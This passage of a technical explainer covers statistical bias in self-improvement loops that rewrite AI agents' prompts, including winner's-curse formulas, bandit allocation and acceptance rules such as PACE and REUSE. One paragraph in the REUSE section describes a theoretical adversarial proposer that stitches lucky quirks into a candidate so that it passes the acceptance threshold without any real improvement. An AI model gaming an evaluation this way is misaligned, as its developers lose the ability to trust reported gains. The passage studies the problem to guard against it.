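*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates the error in the winner's score from regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option. Suppose the shop's chosen prompt scored 72% but would pass only 64% of all tickets, while a rejected prompt would pass 66%. The score is 8 points too high, but the regret is only 2 points. In the paper's simulations, choosing the option with the highest measured average kept regret low, so the winner's curse is mainly a reason to distrust the size of a reported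 gain.

Companies overstate their gains in the same way when they add up the measured effects of features they launched after A/B tests. *MUSE* (2025) explains that the inflation comes from adding up only the experiments that reached significance. Suppose every feature truly adds 1 point and every test has a standard error of 2. A feature then needs a measured gain of at least 3.9 points to reach significance, which takes luck, and the features that pass show an average gain of 4.8. Twenty of them would have a measured total of 96 points but a true total of 20. Running more tests of the same size does not help, because the bias remains even with an infinite number of experiments, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, proposed an estimator that corrects the inflated totals.

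Selection can also favour errors unrelated to a lucky sample. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme for placing refugees in cities, designed so that no placement policy could raise employment above the level of random placement. A common method, which uses a model fitted to past data both to choose placements and to predict their benefit, still gave estimated gains of around 60%. Fitting separate models for choosing and evaluating does not reliably solve this, because both models can make the same systematic errors.

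### A formula for one turn of the loop

Hu and Tang adapt these ideas to a loop in which a proposer writes K candidates and the developer scores them all on the same n selection items. In their model, the candidates' true gains over the incumbent follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the true spread. Each measured gain is the true gain plus two errors. All the candidates share the first error because the loop compares them with the same incumbent. If the incumbent got lucky on these items, every candidate looks worse. The second error is specific to each candidate and has variance v/n, where v, the noise per item, is half the variance across items of the difference between two candidates' results.

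On a fresh selection set, meaning items that played no part in earlier decisions, the shared error averages zero. The measured gain of the best-scoring candidate then exceeds its true gain by an average of

(1 − h²)σκ

Here σ = √(s² + v/n) is the spread of the measured gains within a turn, excluding the shared error, and h² = s²/σ² is the fraction of the variance in measured gains that comes from true differences between candidates. κ is the average of the highest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen.

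σκ is the top scorer's average lead over the mean score of all the candidates in that turn. A fraction h² of that lead is real and the rest is luck. Animal breeders use the same equation, with h² as their symbol for heritability, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. If all candidates are equally good, h² is 0 and the whole lead is luck. In that case, with three candidates and σ equal to 1, the formula gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85.

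Suppose four candidates have a true spread of 3 points and a noise variance of 0.05 per item. With 16 items, σ² is 0.03² + 0.05/16, or about 0.0040, so σ is 6.3 points and h² is 0.22. The overstatement is 0.78 × 6.3 × 1.03, or about 5.1 points. The table shows the same calculation for the shop's 50 tickets and for 256 items, with leads in points.

| Selection items | h² | Measured lead of the top scorer | Real lead | Overstatement |
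|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 0.47 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 256 | 0.82 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Adding items reduces the overstatement and improves the choice of candidate, since the winner's real lead nearly doubles between 16 and 256 items. Adding candidates increases both the real lead and the overstatement. With 16 candidates on 16 items, the real lead rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points and the overstatement from 5.1 to 8.7.

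The formula describes the top scorer whether or not the loop accepts it. Greedy acceptance filters the results again, because a candidate counts as progress only if it beats the incumbent. This biases the log even if each turn has a single candidate, as in the shop. Suppose a revision lowers the true score by 5 points and the measured gain has a standard error of 5 points. The revision beats the incumbent 16% of the time, and when it does, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

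### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which small language models from the Qwen family improve their own instructions. The tasks were TREC, which involves sorting questions into 50 types; Banking77, which involves assigning bank customers' messages to 77 categories; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each turn, the loop showed the language model four of its mistakes, had it write four new instructions, and scored them on a selection set that stayed the same throughout the run.

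In some of the runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items, without feeding the results back into the loop. On TREC, at least 75% of first-turn candidates beat the original sentence. After the first turn, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and on average rewrites lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. A few caused very large drops. Using a larger model to propose the rewrites changed these figures little.

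Hu and Tang also used the held-out scores to check the formula's value for h². They repeatedly split the 600 items into a small selection set and a remainder, picked each turn's best candidate on the selection set, and measured its lead on both parts. With 16 items in the selection set, the lead on the remainder was 1% to 51% of the lead on the selection set. Across nine combinations of model, task and software, and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's prediction of this fraction was off by 0.064 on average. The average error fell to 0.034 when they replaced the normal distribution with the actual distribution of candidates' effects, which has more extreme values.

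#### Inflation by the end of a run

Hu and Tang fixed five hypotheses in writing before the first run of their main study. They drew 600 new held-out items and took the mistakes shown to the proposer from a separate pool, so that enlarging the selection set would not also give the proposer more information. The table shows averages in points over eight greedy runs for each setting.

| Model and task | Final inflation, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
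|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Enlarging the selection set from 16 items to 256 cut the final inflation from 13–20 points to 1–5 points. The drop was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). On TREC, the larger set also led to better instructions. On GSM8K, the difference in held-out gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and on Banking77 the loops did not improve the model.

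Most of the inflation built up early in the run. With 16 items, inflation relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points over the first three turns, 11.8 over turns 4 to 10, and 13.6 from turn 11 onwards. With 256 items, it rose from 0.0 to 1.7. A formula for one decision therefore cannot predict the error in a whole run's reported score.

Hu and Tang predicted fairly well, on average, how much the first accepted change would overstate its gain. They estimated the spread of true effects from earlier pilot runs, allowed for greedy acceptance keeping only apparent gains, and compared the result with 72 changes that the loops accepted in their first turn. With 16 items, these changes overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, against a predicted 9.0. The average overstatement was 3.2 points with 64 items, against a predicted 3.8, and 0.1 points with 256 items, against a predicted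 1.3. The predictions were less accurate for individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points, against a predicted 7.0.

A developer can estimate h² from the loop's own item-by-item results and use it to shrink each winner's lead. Across 151 runs with 16 items, this cut the average overstatement from 10.8 points to 0.7, but in individual settings the corrected estimate was still up to 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high. These errors remain because all candidates share an error through their incumbent, and it does not show up in the differences between them. Estimating that shared error requires items the loop has never used for selection. Hu and Tang used 64 such items and removed the average bias.

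### Prompt optimisers and a competent starting instruction

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction can make easy gains. When Hu and Tang ran the loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, it gained 37 to 39 points on TREC, nearly all of them in the first turn. A developer with an agent already in use will have made the easy improvements, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of its earlier runs. From that start, only 5% of rewrites on TREC were improvements. On Banking77, 45% were improvements, but only 5% raised accuracy by more than 2 points.

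They also measured the prompt optimisers GEPA and MIPROv2. Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and Qwen3.8-27B wrote the prompts. GEPA could use up to 1,000 scored answers. MIPROv2 ran without worked examples and had 24 trials to find the best of 16 instructions. In the table, "reported" is the gain in points on the selection set, and "real" is the gain in points on the 600 held-out items.

| Method and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 items | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 items |
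|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Greedy loop, competent start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, competent start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The restarted loop with 16 items recorded gains of 12 to 15 points, but the model did not improve. The figures come from eight runs per setting. The researchers added the last four runs after seeing results from the first four, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory. The larger selection set reduced the overstatement in both batches.

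GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation items as with 256, even though its reported gains were far too high. Testing a prompt on a smaller validation set uses fewer scored answers, which leaves more of the budget for writing new prompts. Within 1,000 scored answers, GEPA called its proposer about 40 times with 16 items and three to five times with 256. The extra search made up for worse selection, but it also made it more likely that some prompt would score well by luck. When Hu and Tang extended the budget to 2,250 scored answers on TREC, the 16-item runs collected an average of 91 prompts and reported a gain of 45.0 points, when the real gain was 18.5. The formula predicted an overstatement of 14.1 points, about half of the actual 26.5, partly because GEPA had already used the same validation items to decide which prompts to build on.

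MIPROv2 allows a cleaner comparison of validation-set sizes, because its runs with 16 and 256 items used almost identical lists of instructions. On TREC, the larger set raised the real gain from 5.8 to 11.4 points. On Banking77, the 16-item runs returned prompts that were slightly worse than the starting prompt, although they scored 5 points higher on the validation set. With so few items, six to nine candidates sometimes tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first of them.

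GEPA's developers measured its published results on separate test sets, so this is no reason to think those results are inflated. The overstatement is in the validation score, which someone running the optimiser sees at the end and might mistake for the improvement.

### Downward drift on fresh selection sets

Most later rewrites do harm, so a loop that accepts some of them because of lucky scores can get steadily worse. Hu and Tang analyse an idealised loop in which every rewrite lowers accuracy by the same amount and each turn uses a fresh selection set. If p is the probability that at least one candidate outscores the current version, accuracy falls on average by p times that amount in each turn, while every accepted rewrite is logged as a gain.

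Suppose each turn produces four candidate rewrites, and each rewrite lowers true accuracy by 3 points. Suppose also that each candidate's own error has a variance of 0.05 per item, as before, and that the error shared through the incumbent has the same variance, which is close to the proportions Hu and Tang measured. With 16 items, at least one candidate outscores the incumbent in about 65% of turns, and true accuracy falls by an average of 2 points per turn. With 256 items, this happens in about 18% of turns, and the average loss is half a point. Writing more candidates speeds up the decline, because only one has to outscore the incumbent by chance.

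Real proposals vary in quality, so some of the accepted changes are improvements. To measure the net effect, Hu and Tang took the candidates from their fully scored runs and replayed the acceptance decisions one at a time on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance changed the instruction in 44% of decisions, and 58% of the accepted changes were harmful. The average decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. With 128 items, the average decision raised it by 0.50 points.

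The evidence that accuracy declines over whole runs is weaker. In three exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 items, the 1.5B model ended an average of 5.4 points below its starting accuracy. Hu and Tang predicted the same loss in their main study, but it did not replicate. The eight new runs ended 0.6 points below the start on average, with a standard error of 0.7, and only four lost accuracy, although their selection scores rose by 12.5 points. The exploratory loss was not statistically significant either, so it may have been chance.

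### Lock-in on reused selection sets

Both sets of Banking77 runs reused the same selection items in every turn, as most published systems do. After the loop's first success, a prompt that won partly by luck therefore keeps its inflated score, and later prompts have to beat it. The shop's last prompt passed 40 of the 50 selection tickets but only 67% of the held-out ones, which would normally mean 33 or 34 passes out of 50. Suppose the proposer now writes a better prompt that would pass 71% of all tickets. Without similar luck on these 50, it should pass 35 or 36 of them, and the shop will reject it.

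Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. The incumbent's inflation acts as a hidden threshold that each new candidate must clear. Keeping out harmful rewrites would slow the downward drift, but the threshold can also keep out real improvements. It may be lower than the incumbent's full inflation, because a candidate that differs by one line will give many of the same answers and benefit from some of the same luck.

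Some of their measurements fit this account. Scores on 16 items overstated the gains from accepted changes by 5.2 points when the incumbent had itself won on the same items. The formula for fresh items gave 9.7 points. In the fully scored runs, 61% of first-turn candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, but only 1.7% did from turn 11 onwards. On held-out scores, the share fell less, from 50% to 16%.

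The gap between 1.7% and 16% is only weak evidence that the loop was rejecting many good candidates, because most of these apparent improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of a measurement on 600 items. The share of candidates that improved by more than that fell from 32% to 2.3%, nearly as steeply as on the selection set. The loops may have run out of better instructions to find, and Hu and Tang did not separate this possibility from the effect of lock-in.

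Drawing a new selection set each turn would remove the incumbent's accumulated advantage. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, TREC with 64 items. Over three runs, the loop accepted about twice as many changes as when it reused its items (33 against 16), and a larger share of them were harmful (39% against 25%). Its held-out gain was also smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. This agrees with the predicted downward drift on fresh sets, but there were only three runs, the difference in harmful shares was not significant, and the fresh-set runs had fewer usable candidates per turn. Hu and Tang also tried stricter acceptance rules, which did not beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

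### Agents with noisier runs

Hu and Tang studied only written instructions for small models, on classification and mathematics problems with fixed answers. Their largest proposer had 27 billion parameters, and they did not test agents that use tools or write code. An agent's proposals might also differ more in quality than rewrites of a short instruction. Luck matters less when the true differences are larger, so the overstatements measured on TREC and Banking77 may not apply to agents.

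The noise per item is probably higher for agents, however. Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once per item, and the model always chose its most probable next word, so their results contain little variation between runs. DeepSWE-preview, the coding model from the previous section, had a run variance of about 0.11 in one harness. Run variance is part of v, so if the shop's agent varied as much, v would be at least 0.11, compared with 0.05 in the worked example. With v at 0.11 and the same true spread of 3 points, choosing the best of four prompts on 50 tickets would overstate the gain by about 4.1 points instead of 2.4.

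## Dividing runs among candidates and deciding which change to keep

Finding more tickets is the surest way to reduce the influence of luck on the shop's choices. The shop can also give promising candidates a larger share of its runs and require more than a higher score before replacing the incumbent.

### Candidates as arms of a bandit

Suppose the proposer writes eight prompts in one turn and the shop has 200 runs to test them. An even split gives each prompt 25 tickets. But if one prompt passes eight of its first ten tickets and another passes only two, the shop learns little by running the weaker one 15 more times.

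This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each prompt is an arm, and running it on a randomly chosen ticket is a pull, which succeeds if the run passes. A gambler wants to win as much as possible while learning which machine is best. The shop only needs to find the best of the eight prompts, because it gains nothing from a pass on an old ticket. Statisticians call this goal best-arm identification.

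The two goals call for different allocations. A standard method for the gambler, the upper confidence bound (UCB), always pulls the arm with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln t / N)

where Q is the arm's average payout so far, N is the number of times the gambler has pulled it, t is the total number of pulls and c controls how much to explore. UCB soon concentrates on the leader and gives few pulls to its closest rival, although telling the two apart takes runs of both. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*, point out that such methods often find the best arm in the end but are inefficient at it. They suit a live test better, because there every failed run affects a customer.

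### Successive Rejects with eight prompts

Successive Rejects, an algorithm from 2010, drops one candidate at a time. With K candidates it has K − 1 phases. By the end of phase k, every remaining candidate has run on n_k tickets in total, and the one with the lowest score drops out. For a budget of B runs,

n_k = (1/L) × (B − K)/(K + 1 − k), rounded up

where L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). For eight prompts L is 2.218, so with 200 runs n_k is 86.6/(9 − k), rounded up.

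| Phase | Prompts still in | Tickets per prompt by the end | New runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 88 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | 14 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| 5 | 4 | 22 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 29 | 21 |
| 7 | 2 | 44 | 30 |

The total is 196 runs. The last two prompts both run on 44 tickets instead of 25. If they disagree on about a quarter of the tickets, the larger sample reduces the standard error of the difference between them from 10 points to 7.5. The shop should give every prompt the same tickets in the same order, so that the comparisons stay paired.

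The first elimination comes after only 11 tickets per prompt, when a pass rate still has a standard error of about 15 points. But a good prompt is eliminated at that stage only if it scores lowest of the eight, which takes very bad luck. Later eliminations are between prompts with closer pass rates and rest on more tickets. Sequential Halving, a similar but more aggressive method, divides the budget into equal phases and drops the worse half of the prompts after each. With 200 runs, it would try all eight prompts on 8 tickets each, the best four on 16 and the last two on 33. The best prompt would be eliminated if it ranked in the bottom half after the first 8 tickets.

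Better allocation makes the shop more likely to pick the best prompt. The winner's score is still unreliable, because the 44 tickets used to calculate it were also used to decide whether to keep the prompt as a candidate.

### Bandit methods in prompt optimisers

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) used these methods in ProTeGi, an early prompt optimiser. ProTeGi shows a language model some of a prompt's mistakes, then has the model identify what is wrong with the prompt and rewrite it to fix the problem. Each round starts from four prompts, produces up to 32 successors and carries the best four forward.

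They compared several ways of choosing those four on two classification tasks, detecting attempts to get around a chatbot's rules (Jailbreak) and detecting false political statements (Liar). The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of flagged texts that were flagged correctly with the share of true cases the prompt caught. Each method was limited to 50 evaluations per prompt.

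| Method | Jailbreak | Liar |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| UCB | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Successive Rejects | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Successive Halving | 0.80 | 0.62 |

All three bandit methods beat the even split. Pryzant and colleagues had expected Successive Rejects to beat UCB because it is theoretically better at finding the best arm, but UCB did at least as well in every comparison. They suggest that UCB may balance exploration better in practice. ProTeGi also keeps four prompts per round, so finding the single best one matters less than it does in the theory. Each figure averages three trials with 150 test examples, which is too little data to rank the bandit methods.

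Shi and colleagues argued that UCB was poorly suited to choosing prompts and built TRIPLE, a framework that uses best-arm identification instead. One version uses Sequential Halving. Another can drop a prompt after any run, as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. On GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, these two versions improved on earlier selection methods by 3% to 16% on average. Other versions represent each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, so a run of one prompt also helps estimate how well similar prompts perform. This helps most when there are more prompts than runs, since the basic methods need at least one run of each prompt.

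GEPA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test candidates in stages whose sizes are fixed in advance, and according to Hu and Tang, the Huxley-Gödel Machine also uses progressively larger sets of tasks. These stages save runs on weak candidates, but the developer still has to decide how far a surviving candidate must lead the current version before replacing it.

### From greedy acceptance to a Bayes threshold

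Greedy acceptance kept the shop's first revision because it won six tickets against the incumbent and lost three. A fixed-level paired test keeps a candidate only if one that was merely as good as the incumbent would rarely do so well. At the 5% level, a one-sided McNemar's test would have required at least eight wins out of those nine tickets.

Select-then-confirm splits the selection set in half. The shop picks the best candidate on 25 tickets and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other 25. The second 25 were not used to choose the candidate, so its luck on the first 25 does not affect the second comparison. But the second comparison uses only half of the tickets, and it is still greedy, so a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes nearly half of the time.

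None of these rules considers how good the proposer's candidates usually are. Suppose earlier experiments show that the true gains of its candidates average μ, with variance s², and that a measured gain Δ̂ has an independent error with variance e². If gains and errors follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is

μ + [s²/(s² + e²)] × (Δ̂ − μ)

The estimate starts at the proposer's average and moves towards the measurement, further when the measurement is precise. The Bayes rule accepts the candidate if the estimate is above zero. Solving for Δ̂ gives the condition

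Δ̂ > −μe²/s²

Suppose the shop's proposer lowers true accuracy by 3 points on average, the true effects of its candidates have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the error on 50 tickets has a standard deviation of 6. The shop should then keep a revision only if its measured gain exceeds 3 × 36/16, or 6.75 points. The first revision gained 6, so its estimated true gain is slightly negative and the shop should reject it. With 200 tickets, the error would halve and the threshold would fall to 1.7 points. If the average proposal neither helped nor harmed, the threshold would be zero, which is greedy acceptance.

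Hu and Tang estimated μ and s from pilot runs in which they scored every candidate on a large set of held-out items. For their smallest model on TREC, first rewrites gained an average of 5.6 points and later ones lost 9.4, so the rule should be lenient in the first turn and strict afterwards. Their version, the pilot-calibrated gate, also allows for the error that all candidates share because they are compared with the same incumbent. It never accepts a candidate that scored below the incumbent, a restriction they added after an earlier version did so. Even with correct estimates, the rule is optimal only for a single decision, because it ignores how accepting a change affects later turns.

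### How PACE bets on disagreements

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test is a series of bets on the candidate, starting with a wealth of 1. It runs both strategies on one task after another, ignoring tasks on which they agree. At each disagreement it stakes half its current wealth on the candidate, so a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

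If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it wins each disagreement with a probability p of at most one half. The wealth is then multiplied, on average, by

1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p

which is at most 1. The expected wealth therefore never rises above its starting value of 1. If such a candidate reached 20 more than 5% of the time, stopping there would give an expected wealth of more than 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible. Mathematicians know this bound as Ville's inequality. It limits the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20, so the developer can look after every task without raising the rate of false alarms. An ordinary significance test does not allow this.

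After w wins and l losses, the wealth is 1.5^w × 0.5^l. Seven straight wins bring it to 17.1 and eight to 25.6, so a candidate with no losses needs eight wins. With one loss, nine wins bring it to 19.2, so the candidate needs ten. It takes about 1.7 wins to offset each loss. The shop's first revision, with six wins and three losses, would end at 1.4.

Staking half the wealth on each disagreement makes the test insensitive to small gains. In a long test, wealth typically grows only if p ln 1.5 + (1 − p) ln 0.5 is positive, so the candidate must win more than 63% of disagreements. Between 50% and 63%, wealth typically shrinks towards zero, although a few very lucky sequences make the expected wealth rise. The candidate that solved 65 tasks to the incumbent's 60 won 15 of 25 disagreements, or 60%, and would end with a wealth of 0.43. Staking a fifth of the wealth would work better for such a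 candidate, but reaching a wealth of 20 would still typically take about 150 disagreements, or 600 tasks.

### PACE and greedy acceptance on small models

Shawn tested PACE with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solving GSM8K problems. Another model proposed one prompt edit per turn. The acceptance rules used the same 40 items throughout a run, and Shawn then checked the accepted changes on 120 other items. A change counted as false if accuracy on those 120 items did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

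In one set of experiments with five runs per model, Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt so that the proposer could make one large, real improvement by removing it. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 42% were false with the 1.5B model and 30% with the 3B model. PACE accepted only the removal of the planted instruction. With the 1.5B model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points, but PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that Shawn does not claim that the averages differ.

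The other experiments used three runs per model, with answers sampled at temperature 0.7 and no large improvement available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. PACE accepted at most one change across each model's three runs. Greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 4.9 points with the smallest model and by 3.1 with the 1.5B model, though the 1.5B result varied widely between runs. The 3B model lost no accuracy even though all of its roughly 13 changes per run were false, so most of those edits evidently made no difference to its answers.

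A paired test on a fixed number of items did as well as PACE when there was a planted instruction to remove, and made almost as few changes when there wasn't. Removing the instruction gained 57 points, which any test can easily detect. When Shawn planted a milder instruction, whose removal was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, but 17% of the changes made by greedy acceptance were false. Improvements to a working agent are usually even smaller, and Shawn recommends a looser threshold or more items when missing a small gain is worse than accepting a false one.

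### Acceptance rules over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared acceptance rules by the accuracy of the final instruction. They preregistered the study and ran each rule eight times in each of four settings. The table gives each rule's average held-out gain in points with 16 selection items, and the number of changes it accepted over all 32 runs.

| | Greedy | McNemar, 5% level | Select-then-confirm | Pilot-calibrated gate |
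|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |
| Changes accepted | 69 | 3 | 31 | 50 |
| Harmful changes | 19 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

No rule beat greedy acceptance overall. The pilot-calibrated gate ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points below it and select-then-confirm 1.6 ± 1.2 points below (± standard error). Neither difference is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the gate runs from −4.3 to +0.1, which leaves little room for a benefit. McNemar's test had the lowest average gain because it accepted only three changes in 32 runs, though none of them were harmful.

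The gate did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates of μ and s came from a single pilot run. In other tests, Hu and Tang calibrated the gate on a different task, and it still avoided the losses from greedy selection but did no better than an ordinary significance test at the 5% level. A developer therefore needs a pilot on the same task, which takes many held-out items.

The stricter rules did better in Hu and Tang's replays of single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, greedy acceptance lost 0.47 points per decision, while the gate gained 0.28, McNemar's test and select-then-confirm gained 0.06 each, and PACE gained 0.02. The best possible choice each time would have gained 1.40. PACE gained little because 16 items rarely contain eight more wins than losses. With 128 items, the rules differed less, and all gained between 0.43 and 0.66 points per decision.

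Hu and Tang tried a betting test with variable stakes in exploratory runs of the 1.5B model, but they did not run PACE in its published form over whole runs. With 16 items, the test accepted no changes in six runs. With 64 items on TREC, it accepted three changes in three runs and gained 16.0 points, while greedy acceptance made 13 changes and gained 17.8.

### A guarantee for the whole run

PACE limits the chance of accepting a given candidate that is no better than the incumbent, but a loop that tests 100 such candidates could still accept up to five on average. Hu and Tang add that even this guarantee fails if the loop picks the best of several candidates before testing or reuses items that shaped earlier decisions. Shawn acknowledges that the guarantee does not cover a whole run and relies on the experiments to show that reuse does little harm.

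*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents REUSE, a framework that lets a developer use one selection set for the whole run. The developer chooses an error level α. If α is 5%, REUSE guarantees a probability of at least 95% that all the changes the loop accepts are real improvements on the population of tasks from which the selection set came.

The guarantee holds only if the selection set is a random sample that was not used to build the starting agent or the proposer's data. The proposer must also learn nothing from the selection set except which candidates the loop accepted, so it cannot see their scores or their results on individual items. The proposer can use any other data freely.

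Accept-or-reject decisions still reveal something about the selection set, but the possibilities are few enough to count. Suppose the shop tests one candidate per turn and has accepted three of the first nine. There are 84 ways in which those three acceptances could fall among nine turns. Each sequence, together with the proposer's own data and random choices, determines the next candidate without any further look at the selection tickets, so an ordinary paired test is valid for that candidate. REUSE divides α among all the tests that could arise under any sequence. At turn t, after p acceptances and with K candidates per turn, each candidate gets an error allowance of

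δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to place p acceptances among the earlier turns. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues spend half of δ on the paired test and half on a lower bound for the size of the gain. Adding up the lower bounds gives a certified minimum for the total improvement.

The allowance shrinks quickly. In the shop's first turn, a candidate would need eight wins without a loss. In the tenth turn, after three acceptances, a candidate would need 23, nearly half of the 50 tickets.

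Sun and colleagues show that, for one broad class of rules, the threshold must rise roughly this fast to protect against every possible proposer. They construct a proposer that combines small real improvements with random quirks, so each acceptance reveals a quirk that happens to do well on the selection set. The proposer then puts all the successful quirks into one candidate with no real improvement, which scores well enough to pass a threshold that rises more slowly. An ordinary language model does not search this deliberately, so REUSE may be stricter than most loops need.

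#### Tests of REUSE

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a conventional machine-learning problem, predicting forest type from map data. In each of 200 turns, Qwen2.5-7B proposed up to eight changes to the prediction program. The loops used 2,000 or 10,000 items to select changes, and the researchers measured real gains on 50,000 others. The table gives gains in points, accepted changes per run, and total false changes in 30 runs.

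| Rule | Gain, 2,000 items | Changes per run | False changes | Gain, 10,000 items | Changes per run | False changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 |
| Paired test, 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Paired test, 5% shared among all tests | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

REUSE accepted no false changes, while about a fifth of the changes kept by greedy acceptance were false. The two methods gained equally, so the false changes did little damage. Sun and colleagues call the test at the 5% level "PACE-style", but it is an ordinary McNemar test without betting or early stopping, so its results do not apply to PACE.

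The test that shared its 5% allowance among all 1,600 possible comparisons ignored decision sequences and also made no false acceptances, so the experiment does not show that counting those sequences was necessary. REUSE's stricter accounting also does not explain why it gained three times as much as that test with 2,000 items. REUSE is more lenient only early in a run. By turn 10, after one acceptance, its allowance for the paired test is at most 0.000004, compared with 0.00003 for the simpler rule. REUSE probably gained more because its candidates were better. Its settings include a minimum score on 20,000 separate development examples, which would keep weak candidates away from the selection set. A developer could add such a filter to any acceptance rule.

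### Why the experiments disagree

The disagreement comes partly from what the researchers counted. Shawn emphasises false changes, and greedy acceptance does badly on that measure in all three studies. The studies agree more closely on final accuracy, which Hu and Tang emphasise. Greedy acceptance matched PACE with Shawn's 1.5B model when the planted instruction was present, and it matched REUSE on forest types. Shawn's clearest loss of accuracy came from three runs of the smallest model.

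The proposals also differed. Shawn's loops produced either one very large improvement or none, so a rule that rejected nearly everything else lost almost nothing. On TREC, Hu and Tang's Qwen2.5 models made only 38% to 54% of their total gain in the first turn and the rest in later steps too small for a strict test on 16 items to detect. Their Banking77 results look more like Shawn's. Few rewrites helped, and McNemar's test did slightly better than greedy acceptance by accepting nothing.

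A strict rule rejects fewer real improvements when the selection set is large. If two strategies disagree on a tenth of the items, the standard error of a measured gain is about 8 percentage points with 16 items and 0.7 with 2,000. REUSE could therefore require very strong evidence and still accept improvements of a few points, but most agent developers have far fewer than 2,000 tasks.

Lock-in may also have helped greedy acceptance in Hu and Tang's whole runs by making later candidates harder to accept, as a stricter rule would. Greedy acceptance did worst in the replays on fresh items, which had no lock-in.

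The shop's four accepted revisions led by at most three tickets, so none would have passed McNemar's test at the 5% level, and PACE would almost certainly have rejected all four as well. The shop would then have kept its original prompt and missed a 7-point gain on the held-out tickets. It would also have avoided the sixth revision, which led to early closures, but only because 50 tickets provide so little evidence. With several thousand tickets, both tests would probably have accepted that revision, since it did raise the script's pass rate.

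## Strategies that fit the search tasks and little else

More tasks and stricter tests make an improvement loop less likely to keep a change that scored well by chance. They are less effective at catching a change that helps only on the tasks used to develop it, such as a prompt line about one courier's lost parcels.

### A rule that works in one repository

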